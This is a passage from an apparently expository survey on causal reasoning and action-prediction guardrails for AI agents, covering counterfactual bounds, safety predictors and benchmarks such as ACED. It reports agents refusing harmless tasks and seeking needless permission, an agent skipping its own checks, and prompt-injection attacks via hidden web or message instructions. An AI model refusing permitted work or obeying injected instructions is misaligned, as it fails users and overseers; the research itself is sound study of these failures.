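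*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that recording another variable can also help. Suppose the disk was nearly full in half of the high-load periods with a restart and in half of those without one. With a full disk, the outage rate is 0.8 after a restart and 0.3 otherwise. With a free disk, it is 0 after a restart and 0.9 otherwise. The average outage rates are still 0.4 after a restart and 0.6 otherwise, but the disk must have been full in any outage after a restart, and the probability that the restart caused that outage now lies between 0.625 and 0.875.

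*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves sharp bounds for variables with any number of values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to tighten bounds using a causal graph that is only partly known.

Models A and B illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that data from one level of Pearl's ladder almost never settle questions at a higher level. The data would settle the question here in the special case where high-load periods without a restart never had outages. Both bounds would then be 1, and restarts would have caused every outage that followed them. The theorem also limits what an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

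### How Gumbel-max models choose an answer

Many studies of agents and language models nevertheless give a single counterfactual answer, usually by assuming a Gumbel-max model. The model draws an outcome by taking the logarithm of each outcome's probability, adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and selecting the outcome with the highest total. Outcomes drawn this way follow the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst infers which random numbers could have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, and changes the probabilities.

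After a high-load restart, the logarithms are −0.92 for an outage and −0.51 for no outage. If the random numbers were 1.0 and 0.2, the totals are 0.08 and −0.31, so an outage occurs. Without the restart, the logarithms swap and the totals become 0.49 and −0.72, so an outage still occurs. Any other random numbers that produced the outage would give the same result, because removing the restart only makes an outage more likely. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives a probability of exactly 0 that the restart caused the outage, as model A does.

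Oberst and Sontag introduced this use of Gumbel-max models. It relies on an assumption they call counterfactual stability, under which an outcome changes in the counterfactual only if some alternative has gained probability relative to the one observed. The assumption is often reasonable, but they point out that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max mechanism from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They give an example with four outcomes in which two equally valid ways of drawing the outcome lead to different counterfactuals.

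*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same model to a language model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to generate counterfactual versions of students' writing, by recording the random numbers, changing the language model's input and replaying the draw with the same numbers. If the software drew its tokens this way, the replay matches the real mechanism. If it used another sampling routine, or an analyst has only the finished text, the random numbers are partly made up.

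Even a faithful replay may answer the wrong question about an agent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If we ask what the agent would have done on meeting a lion, replaying the token choice makes "2" more likely, but in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal.

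Their alternative carries over the meaning of the action. It labels the observed action, for example as cautious or courageous. It then infers which label the agent's choice would have had in the new situation and selects actions that fit. The method needs only samples from the language model. On a set of choice-based games, short biographies and Reddit comments, its counterfactuals kept the meaning of the original actions more consistently than token-level ones did. But a person or another language model must choose the labels, so this method also depends on well-chosen variables.

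### Intervals over all compatible models

A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers across every causal model that fits the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. In one small example, a certain move has a probability of 0.6. After a different move is observed, the Gumbel-max model gives the first move a counterfactual probability of 0.65, but the range across all the models that fit the data is 0 to 1.

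Ranges that wide are useless for planning, especially over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. The second is that, in the counterfactual, the observed outcome never becomes less likely and a possible outcome that did not occur never becomes more likely. In the example, these assumptions narrow the range to a single value, 0.6. This result is more robust than a Gumbel-max answer, but it is reliable only if both assumptions hold.

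Their later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities. They look for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have secured a better result under every compatible model. In Frozen Lake, a small game about crossing ice, their policies had an average worst-case value of 34.6, against −4.8 for policies from a Gumbel-max model. Policies designed for the worst case should win this comparison, so the size of the gap matters more than its direction. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change, so someone using it to review a failed run could recommend a fix that would not have been enough.

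### Simulated and real data

Developers of causal discovery algorithms mostly test them on simulated data, where the true graph is known. Li and colleagues compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, including operational ones such as hospitals and transport. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

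The best method without experimental data, a pretrained neural network called FoundCause, scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on average across the three families of simulated systems. On 13 real datasets, it scored 0.21, and another pretrained network, CDFM, came first with only 0.39. The classic PC algorithm scored 0.31 on the largest simulated family, barely above the 0.28 scored by a control that orders the variables randomly. Adding data beyond about 2,000 records helped little.

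One reason for such gaps is that in many simulators, variables further down the causal chain vary more, so an algorithm can guess the arrows' directions by sorting the variables by variance. Pretrained networks may also have seen similar simulators in training.

The graphs for the real datasets come from experts or published experiments, and nobody has verified them, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference graphs. The datasets are also few, and scores vary widely between them. Simulation is the only way to vary one condition at a time with a known truth, and *CausalProfiler* (2025) calls it indispensable but insufficient. Even so, an operator cannot assume that an algorithm that did well in simulation will produce a mostly correct graph from real data. Experimental data improved the results of some methods on the real datasets, including TabCausal, which reached 0.46, but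 others gained nothing.

### What an agent can do

An agent that doubts its causal model can report a range. If load is missing from the logs, Tian and Pearl's bounds still limit the effect of a restart. In 17% of all periods, a restart was followed by an outage, and in 33%, a restart was not followed by one. The outage rate must therefore be between 17% and 67% under a policy of always restarting, and the same method gives 14% to 64% for never restarting. These ranges almost coincide, so the agent should report that it cannot tell from the logs whether restarts help.

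The agent can test some assumptions by checking their consequences. If restarts never cause an outage that would not otherwise have happened, the overall outage rate must lie between the rate under constant restarting and the rate under none. Here the overall rate, 0.31, lies between 0.25 and 0.40. A rate outside that range would have refuted the assumption, but passing the test doesn't prove it.

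An experiment can both reveal a missing confounder and measure the effect. If the agent flipped a coin to decide whether to restart in each of about 300 periods, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between outage rates of 25% and 40%. The outage rate during the test would be 32.5%, compared with 31% under the agent's current policy, so the test would cause about five extra outages.

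When an experiment is too dangerous, or the question concerns a single past case, the agent should defer to a person and explain what it could not determine. For the outage after the high-load restart, it should report that the probability of causation could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and ask whether anyone has a record of the disk.

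## Predicting the consequences of an action before taking it

An agent with a causal model, even an imperfect one, can try out an action on the model before carrying it out. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate actions, including doing nothing.
2. For each candidate, predict the state of the system over the next few steps.
3. Reject every candidate whose predicted states break a safety rule at any step.
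4. Choose the remaining candidate with the best predicted result. If none remain, defer, which means taking no action and handing the decision to a person.

Suppose the maintenance agent's safety rule is that the predicted probability of an outage must not exceed 0.3. At low load, the probability is 0.1 with a restart and 0.2 without one. Both options pass, and the agent restarts because the expected loss is lower (15 units rather than 20, using the losses given earlier). At high load, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent rejects both options and calls an engineer.

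The check depends on the model's accuracy. If the logs don't include load, the model predicts a 34% chance of an outage with a restart and 28% without one. The agent then decides not to restart, even at high load, when doing nothing leads to an outage 60% of the time.

The prediction has to cover several steps because some harm appears only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the operating system's own version of Python to get a project running. The next screen looks fine, but the change breaks the package manager and other services, and fixing it may require reinstalling the system.

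### Prediction in words

The simplest predictor is a language model that describes what an action will do. In SafePred, a language model first turns the operator's safety documents into a list of policies. Before each action, the predictor receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the next screen and the action's long-term effect on the task, and lists the policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent has to revise its plan and propose another action. The long-term prediction is a single judgement rather than a step-by-step simulation, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable when screens change unpredictably.

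SafePred was tested on an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the 100 desktop tasks of the OS-Harm benchmark, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share that completed the task rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions from an attacker, compliance rose from 55% to 98%.

The evidence about delayed harm is much weaker. The percentages imply that 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. SafePred completed 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, so it completed 11 long-term tasks, one more than the agent did with no guardrail. (Chen and colleagues list a long-term success rate of 35%, apparently the overall figure.) The number of long-term tasks on which the agent complied rose from 41 to 44. Removing the long-term prediction returned these numbers to 10 and 41, so the prediction may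 well help, but by only a few tasks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on newer models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The agent could choose to consult a predictor in one condition, while in another the predictor checked actions and could block them. The table compares the blocking condition with having no predictor. The first two columns of results come from digital office workflows and use scales from 0 to 100. The last shows the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed and the benchmark confirmed as safe.

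| Agent's model | Safety score, office | Task completion, office | Completed safely, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer in the office tasks, but only one did better in the household tasks. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task in the office and 3.2 times as many in the household. Optional consultation had little effect. Office safety scores changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, and GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks.

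The predictors often missed risks, especially several steps ahead, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a predictor catches 30 of them and raises 38 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.2%, slightly below the 95% of a predictor that never warns. An operator choosing a predictor should therefore look at the share of risky actions it catches.

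Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with bad ones to test whether the agent used their content. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing real predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a task completion score of only 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. At least some of the benefit of blocking therefore comes from interrupting the agent, regardless of the prediction's content.

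They then replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment that actually ran the proposed action. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions (85.1). Knowing the true result of the next step did not prevent violations later in the run. In one trace, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as a reason to skip its own checks.

#### Why predictions in words go wrong

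The predictor usually has too little information about the system. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in a prompt, so whoever selects the context may leave out the evidence needed to predict what happens next. For the maintenance agent, the missing evidence could be one line in a configuration file.

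Errors also build up over several steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict how environments respond raised its accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. For example, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up where to route the message, and so chose a fix that worked. But if each step had an independent 78.3% chance of being right, three steps in a row would all be right only 48% of the time.

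Other people's actions make consequences harder to predict. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), agents played the strategy game Diplomacy and used a language model to predict the board after each possible move. This helped mainly when the model also had the other players' upcoming moves as input. Without them, plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the game. An operations agent faces the same problem when engineers are working on the same incident.

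*DreamGuard* (2026) reduces the computation needed for prediction by replacing the language model with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system that simulates each candidate action and has a judge rate its confidence in the result. If no candidate is good enough, the system sends the low-rated ones back to the agent with reasons.

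#### Answering what-if questions

Two benchmarks test the underlying skill, reasoning about what would follow from a change. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, WhatIfBench, which has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so the benchmark scores the explanation in two ways. For the process score, a language model converts the answer into a graph of claims linked by causal arrows, and a judge checks whether the answer supports each arrow. The score is the percentage of arrows that pass. For the rubric score, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it stays true to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

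Six leading models averaged between 52.0 (GLM-5.1) and 64.6 (GPT-5.5) out of 100 on the process and rubric scores combined. They did better in science and engineering than in history and society, with average process scores of 66 and 53 and average rubric scores of 55 and 51. Most of the gap is therefore in how well the answers connect their steps, which the process score measures.

The gap in scores between fields also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its process score fell from 73 to 64 in science and engineering and rose from 57 to 68 in history and society, while its overall process score hardly changed. This makes it doubtful that the models simply understand physical systems better than social ones.

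The most common fault in every model's weak answers was a causal gap, a jump from the premise to a distant consequence without the steps between. A planner needs those steps, because an unsafe state may occur in one of them. The process score measures whether an answer supports its own claims, but Wang and colleagues say it does not establish whether those claims are true. An agent could give a fully connected explanation of why deleting a file is harmless and still be wrong.

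*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) took 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have measured, and asked four models what would have happened without each one. In some cases, the evidence contradicts most people's expectations. Day-care centres in Israel that introduced fines for late pickup saw more late parents, apparently because the fine turned a moral duty into a service with a price. The models answered the day-care question correctly only 39% of the time.

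Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but this overstates the models' ability. Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always no, so the models' 98.7% accuracy on them is weak evidence of skill. On the 26 questions that asked whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same, accuracy was 69.3%.

On these 26 cases, the models did about as well on counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). When He asked them to reason step by step, accuracy rose by 26.7 points on obvious cases but by only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models start from the intuitive answer when they reason and only partly overcome it. That is plausible, although only eight of the 26 cases were counter-intuitive, and the three people who judged which results were surprising agreed only modestly.

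The strongest model, GPT-5.2, answered 94.5% of the counter-intuitive questions correctly, against 43.2% for the older GPT-4.1. Newer models are probably better still, so relying on ordinary intuition may no longer be the main danger. More worrying for agents, average accuracy on the 26 questions fell from 72% to 34%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt mentioned that some analysts believed the policy had no effect. A colleague's mistaken diagnosis in an incident ticket could mislead an agent in a similar way.

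### A causal influence diagram in the prompt

A language model may predict better if it first writes down what affects what. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have it draw a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with additional nodes for the agent's decisions and for the outcomes it values. (Researchers also use these diagrams to analyse what an agent has an incentive to do.) The method has three steps:

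1. The model receives the user's instruction and the list of possible actions, and builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. A checking function looks for loops and disconnected parts.
2. The harness converts the diagram to text and puts it in the agent's prompt. Before acting, the agent identifies where it is in the diagram and considers which actions would be helpful and which could cause harm.
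3. After each action, the model may update the diagram with any new risks it has observed.

In one test, a user asked a phone agent to forward the most recent message to a contact. The causal diagram linked the choice of action to two outcomes, successful forwarding and a privacy violation. The message contained a verification code, and the agent asked for the user's consent. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that the code was sensitive but forwarded it.

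The diagram contains no functions or probabilities, so the agent cannot use it to calculate the effect of an action. It is more like a list of possible consequences with arrows, and it may not be a correct causal graph. In Hahm and colleagues' example for running code, "execute" and "reject" appear as two separate decisions rather than two options within one, and the user's instruction has an arrow to "reject" but none to "execute". The checking function does not catch such errors.

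#### Results

RedCode-Exec is a set of 4,050 tests in which an agent is asked to run or write harmful code. An agent using GPT-4o refused 18% of the requests with a basic prompt, 31% with a prompt that told it to be careful, and 47% with the diagram. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70% to 54% and then 42%. The diagram also gave the highest refusal rate for each of the other three models, between 35% and 51%.

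The gains were smaller on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests such as fraud and drug dealing, because ordinary safety prompts already led to many refusals. With GPT-4o, the diagram raised the refusal rate by 13 points to 87%. It also lowered the agents' scores on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, because the agents refused some of them. These tasks resemble the harmful ones, for instance buying distilled water on the dark web. Hahm and colleagues regard the refusals as appropriate caution, but a user with a legitimate request would see them as failures.

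In a set of phone tasks, success on low-risk tasks also fell by up to 14% with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages that the user had told them to read. Each action cost about three times as much as with an ordinary prompt.

#### Whether the causal diagram does the work

The prompts that contain the diagram also tell the agent to explain the risks and judge whether the request is safe, so those instructions alone could produce an improvement. Hahm and colleagues did not compare the real diagram with a plain list of the same risks, or with a diagram whose arrows had been shuffled, to separate the diagram's effect from that of the instructions.

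The only ablation (a test that removes one component) stopped the model from updating the diagram after each action. On the phone tasks, refusals of risky requests fell from 80% to 37%, because many risks appeared only during the task. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is in the request itself, refusals barely changed (46.9% against 46.4%). But the instruction to update the diagram also requires the model to describe every risk in what it has just seen, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the arrows either.

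Other evidence suggests that asking a model to reason about safety may produce much of the gain without a causal diagram. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse, but no diagram. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90%, and the agents still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks. The experiments differ too much to compare their numbers directly.

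The diagram experiments also used models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. No independent test on newer models seems to have appeared. The improvement from 31% to 47% is therefore evidence about the whole prompt with those models, and it may be larger, smaller or absent with newer ones.

Letting the agent update its own diagram creates another weakness. When an attacker hid instructions in a message or web post, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes to the diagram. With the diagram, Gemini resisted 1 of 10 such attacks, GPT-4o resisted 7 and Claude resisted all 10.

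### A learned structural model

A predictor can also learn a structural causal model from data and calculate with it. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this in simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables, where the true effects of every action are known. Each variable has its own equation:

zᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(Aᵢ ⊙ z(t)) + εᵢ(t)

Here z(t) lists the values of all variables at time t. Aᵢ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the direct causes of variable i, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so variables that aren't direct causes drop out. The function fᵢ is a small neural network, and εᵢ(t) is noise. Training fits the networks and the lists Aᵢ together, with a penalty for each arrow to remove unnecessary ones.

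An action sets one or more variables to chosen values. The model skips the equations for those variables and computes the rest as usual, which is what the do() operator requires. Suppose the variables are load, queue length and response time, and only queue length affects response time. If the agent empties the queue, the model predicts a change in queue length at the next time step and in response time one step later. A planner that looked only one step ahead would miss the effect on response time.

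Madapathi's planner simulates each of six candidate actions three steps ahead. It discards any predicted to bring a designated safety variable to a threshold, and defers if none remain. Otherwise it picks the remaining candidate with the best predicted value of a goal variable. The safety variable is the one with the most direct and indirect causes in the true graph, so the planner has to trace the effects of actions through other variables. In a quarter of the tests, no candidate is safe.

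The comparison models were three neural networks that treat the action as one more input. Because some systems are harder than others, Madapathi rescaled the rate of unsafe outcomes v:

(v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle)

The oracle is a planner that uses the true equations, and v_none is the rate for a planner that assumes actions have no effect. In one 10-variable system, the rate was 3.7% for the oracle, 37.7% without a model (v_none), and 7.6% for the structural model, so the rescaled rate is (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7) ≈ 0.11. The table gives averages, and lower numbers are safer.

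| System and actions | Learned structural model | Best other model | Structural model given the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the structural model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. Its advantage is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. On those actions, it was safer in 13 of 15 runs. The results for 20 variables also favor the structural model but come from only two systems.

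Much of the other models' deficit arose because they had to learn from data that setting a variable gives it the chosen value. Madapathi added a wrapper that predicted the next state without the action and then overwrote the variables the action sets. This lowered one model's rescaled rate from 0.45 to 0.36 on the smaller systems, and the best of the other models in the table all use the wrapper. An operator who knows which variables an action sets can add the same rule to any predictor.

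Even the planner that used the structural model caused unsafe outcomes in 8% to 21% of tests, depending on the system, compared with 4% to 16% for the oracle. Supplying the true graph barely helped on the smaller systems, so most of the remaining error came from the fitted functions and noisy measurements. The planner also treated each prediction as certain. A safety margin around the threshold would probably have prevented some of these outcomes, but it would also have caused more deferrals.

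#### Failure with learned variables

The model did well when its variables were the ones the agent observes and acts on. Madapathi also tested a version that first compressed the observations into new variables. This version was the worst planner on average, with rescaled rates of 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, where 1 means no better than ignoring the action.

Nothing in training made each learned variable correspond to the observed variable in the same position, so an action meant to set the queue length could instead set some mixture of load and response time. The learned graph connected these mixtures, and on the larger systems it contained 62 wrong arrows on average, about as many as there were true ones. Using a causal model with these wrong variables was worse than using no causal structure.

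#### A withdrawn claim

Madapathi re-ran his experiments and withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the work because of two errors. He had reported that the structural model reduced unsafe outcomes to 0.5%, from 18% with a Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models).

The training penalties removed every arrow from the graph the model learned, and the model's predictions depended only on the action. Madapathi found 8 differences between the learned and true graphs and took this to mean the learned graph was accurate. But the true graph had 8 arrows, so a graph with no arrows differs from it by exactly that many.

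An empty graph could still score well because the test didn't require any causal knowledge. Each candidate action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that setting a variable to 2 makes it about 2. The unsafe values, from 1.6 to 2.5, were also outside the training range of −1.5 to 1.5, and the Transformer failed to extrapolate to them. When Madapathi moved the thresholds so that all the values fell inside the training range, the Transformer's rate of unsafe outcomes dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%.

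A test of a commercial agent could easily repeat both errors. A test of foresight has to place the harm at least one causal step away from the action, and a reported graph error is hard to interpret without the number of arrows in the true graph.

### When an ordinary predictive model is enough

An agent doesn't always need a causal model to predict the effect of its actions. Madapathi notes that a model trained only to predict the next state from the current state and the action gives the correct interventional answer when the agent sees the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the result. In symbols,

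P(next state | state, do(action)) = P(next state | state, action)

The restart example meets these conditions only if the logs record load.

The training data must also include enough examples of the actions the agent will consider and the states it will face. In Madapathi's simulations, the actions in the training data were random, so no hidden variable could have influenced them and the data was unconfounded. The experiments therefore don't show how any of the models would perform on logs of engineers who acted on unrecorded information. An agent that is allowed to experiment can produce unconfounded data itself.

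With unconfounded data, the benefit of causal structure is that a model can combine effects it learned separately. A maintenance agent may have seen many restarts and many cache clearances but never both at once. A structural model can predict the result of doing both by replacing two equations and keeping the rest, whereas an ordinary model has to extrapolate how the two inputs combine. In simulations with only 500 training steps, the structural model and the best ordinary model were almost equally safe when an action set one variable (0.31 against 0.32), but the structural model was safer when an action set two (0.29 against 0.48).

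## Finding a cause by running experiments

When a system has broken for unknown reasons, an agent has to find the cause before it can choose a repair. If the agent is allowed to change the system's settings, it can run experiments instead of relying on logs. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language-model agents do this. In one part, ACED-REPAIR, the agent must work out for itself what to test, and in the other, ACED-QUERY, it receives a specific causal question.

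### A production system with a hidden fault

Each ACED-REPAIR world is a structural causal model of a production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. A hidden cause has lowered the system's true objective. The agent never sees that objective, but it does see a reported outcome that usually tracks it and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals.

Some controls, called levers, act on the cause. Others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing. The names and units are realistic, but the designers assigned the roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal which controls are levers.

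The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or run Python code on the data collected so far. It finishes by recommending a fix and explaining the cause.

In one greenhouse world, the plants yield about 690 grams per square metre per week. Irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, far below the best setting of 25.6, which deprives the plants of micronutrients and damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because a hidden factor, the planting cohort, affects all of them. An agent that changes only irrigation can see that it affects yield, but must still find the best setting. At 25.6 pulses a day, the yield rises to about 1,040 grams.

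ACED-REPAIR has nine causal structures, each designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing will fail. The last three columns of the table show how often each model's recommended fix worked.

| Structure | What misleads the agent | What works | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded signal looks like a cause | Change the setting upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
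| Selection | The records omit some units | Compare interventions | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the lever the counter-intuitive way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Find and dose that setting | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves only the reported outcome | Ignore that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
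| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | Try doses on both sides | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Competing causes | Each of two causes explains part of the loss | Fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat by a measured marker and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

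The restart example is a confounded reversal because restarts prevented outages but were associated with more of them in the logs. A surrogate trap in a data centre might be a setting that makes a health check pass while customers still get errors.

### Scoring the fix and the explanation

The score for a fix is the share of the possible improvement that it recovers:

B(fix) = max(0, (U(fix) − U(nothing)) / (U(best) − U(nothing)))

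Here U is the average true objective in the simulator after an intervention, and "best" is the best intervention that a search over up to three controls found. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If yield were the true objective in the greenhouse and the best possible result were 1,040 grams, a fix that reached 900 grams would score 210/350 = 0.6 and fail.

The second score is for the agent's account of the cause. The agent names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the confounded decoys, and states whether raising each lever helps or harms. The score is the average over these items, and the account passes at 0.8. Suppose the greenhouse has one lever and two decoys, and the agent gets the marker and the lever right but lists only one decoy. Its decoy item scores 0.5, so the account passes with (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83. With the wrong marker, the account would score at most 0.67 and fail.

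A world counts as accepted only if both the fix and the account pass.

### Results

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 worlds, six for each structure. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. For GPT-6 Astra, 6% is one success in 18 attempts. The pass mark makes these worlds harder, because an agent that fixes one of two equally important causes scores about 0.5 and fails. But agents rarely even recommended fixes for both causes. Opus 5.5 ran on a larger set of 540 worlds, and in three hidden-subtype worlds it wrote the right policy for the subgroups but left out the fix for the other cause.

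A simple script fixed 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The script measures one batch, ranks the settings by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the one or two most promising. It uses correlation only to decide what to test, so a misleading correlation does less harm. A setting whose correlation has the wrong sign can still rank near the top, and testing it in both directions reveals its true effect. But the script never fixed a world with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and it explained the mechanism poorly.

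The comparison somewhat favours the script, which keeps all its data in memory. An agent sees only the result of its last action and its own notes, although it can run code on the stored data.

### Where the investigations stop

Chen and colleagues graded every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation, which let them see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of worlds in which each model reached each milestone in its first run.

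| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

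The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and moved it in the helpful direction, but in about half the worlds they never ran a working fix, usually because they lacked the right dose or a second control. Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, because it didn't test a lever on its own or didn't move it in the helpful direction. Agents that had run a working fix recommended one 95% of the time.

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. The share was more than 80% for the two GPT-6 models and about 44% for Opus 5.5.

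When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history of its run, its acceptance rose from 41% to 56%. The same change raised the share of worlds that Opus 5.5 fixed from 39% to 52%, but its acceptance rose only from 17% to 19%, so it repaired more systems without explaining many more. Doubling the budget to 30 experiments raised Opus 5.5's acceptance to 30%. These are single runs on 54 worlds, and GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance ranged from 22% to 43% across three identical runs, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

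### When someone else asks the question

Some questions in ACED-QUERY are yes/no questions about a named relationship, such as whether one variable affects another. Guessing scores about 50% on these, and nine of the 17 models tested reached at least 96% with at least one agent design. Harder questions ask for all the causes of a variable, or for a decision, such as which treatment helps without harming a protected group. The best model, Opus 5.5, got 94% of the harder questions right.

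Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions but recommended a working fix for only about one of the 54 broken systems. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repair, scored between 41% and 77% on the harder questions, depending on the agent design. A high score on well-posed causal questions therefore does not reliably show that an agent can investigate a fault.

Agents did worst on decisions with a safety constraint, which required them to improve a target without worsening a protected outcome. Across all models, they succeeded in 45% to 55% of these cases, compared with 71% to 86% for the other types of decision.

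### A repair does not show that the agent knows the cause

If a service crashes because of a memory leak, a restart brings it back but does not fix the leak. An overseer who sees the service recover may conclude that the agent understood the fault, close the incident and not expect another crash.

ACED-REPAIR is imperfect evidence of this gap, because an agent can choose the right lever for the right reason and still fail the explanation check by naming the wrong marker. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Agents had to restore simulated organisms to health and name the gene or signal at fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. Changing a gene further down the causal chain can compensate for the fault without correcting its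 source.

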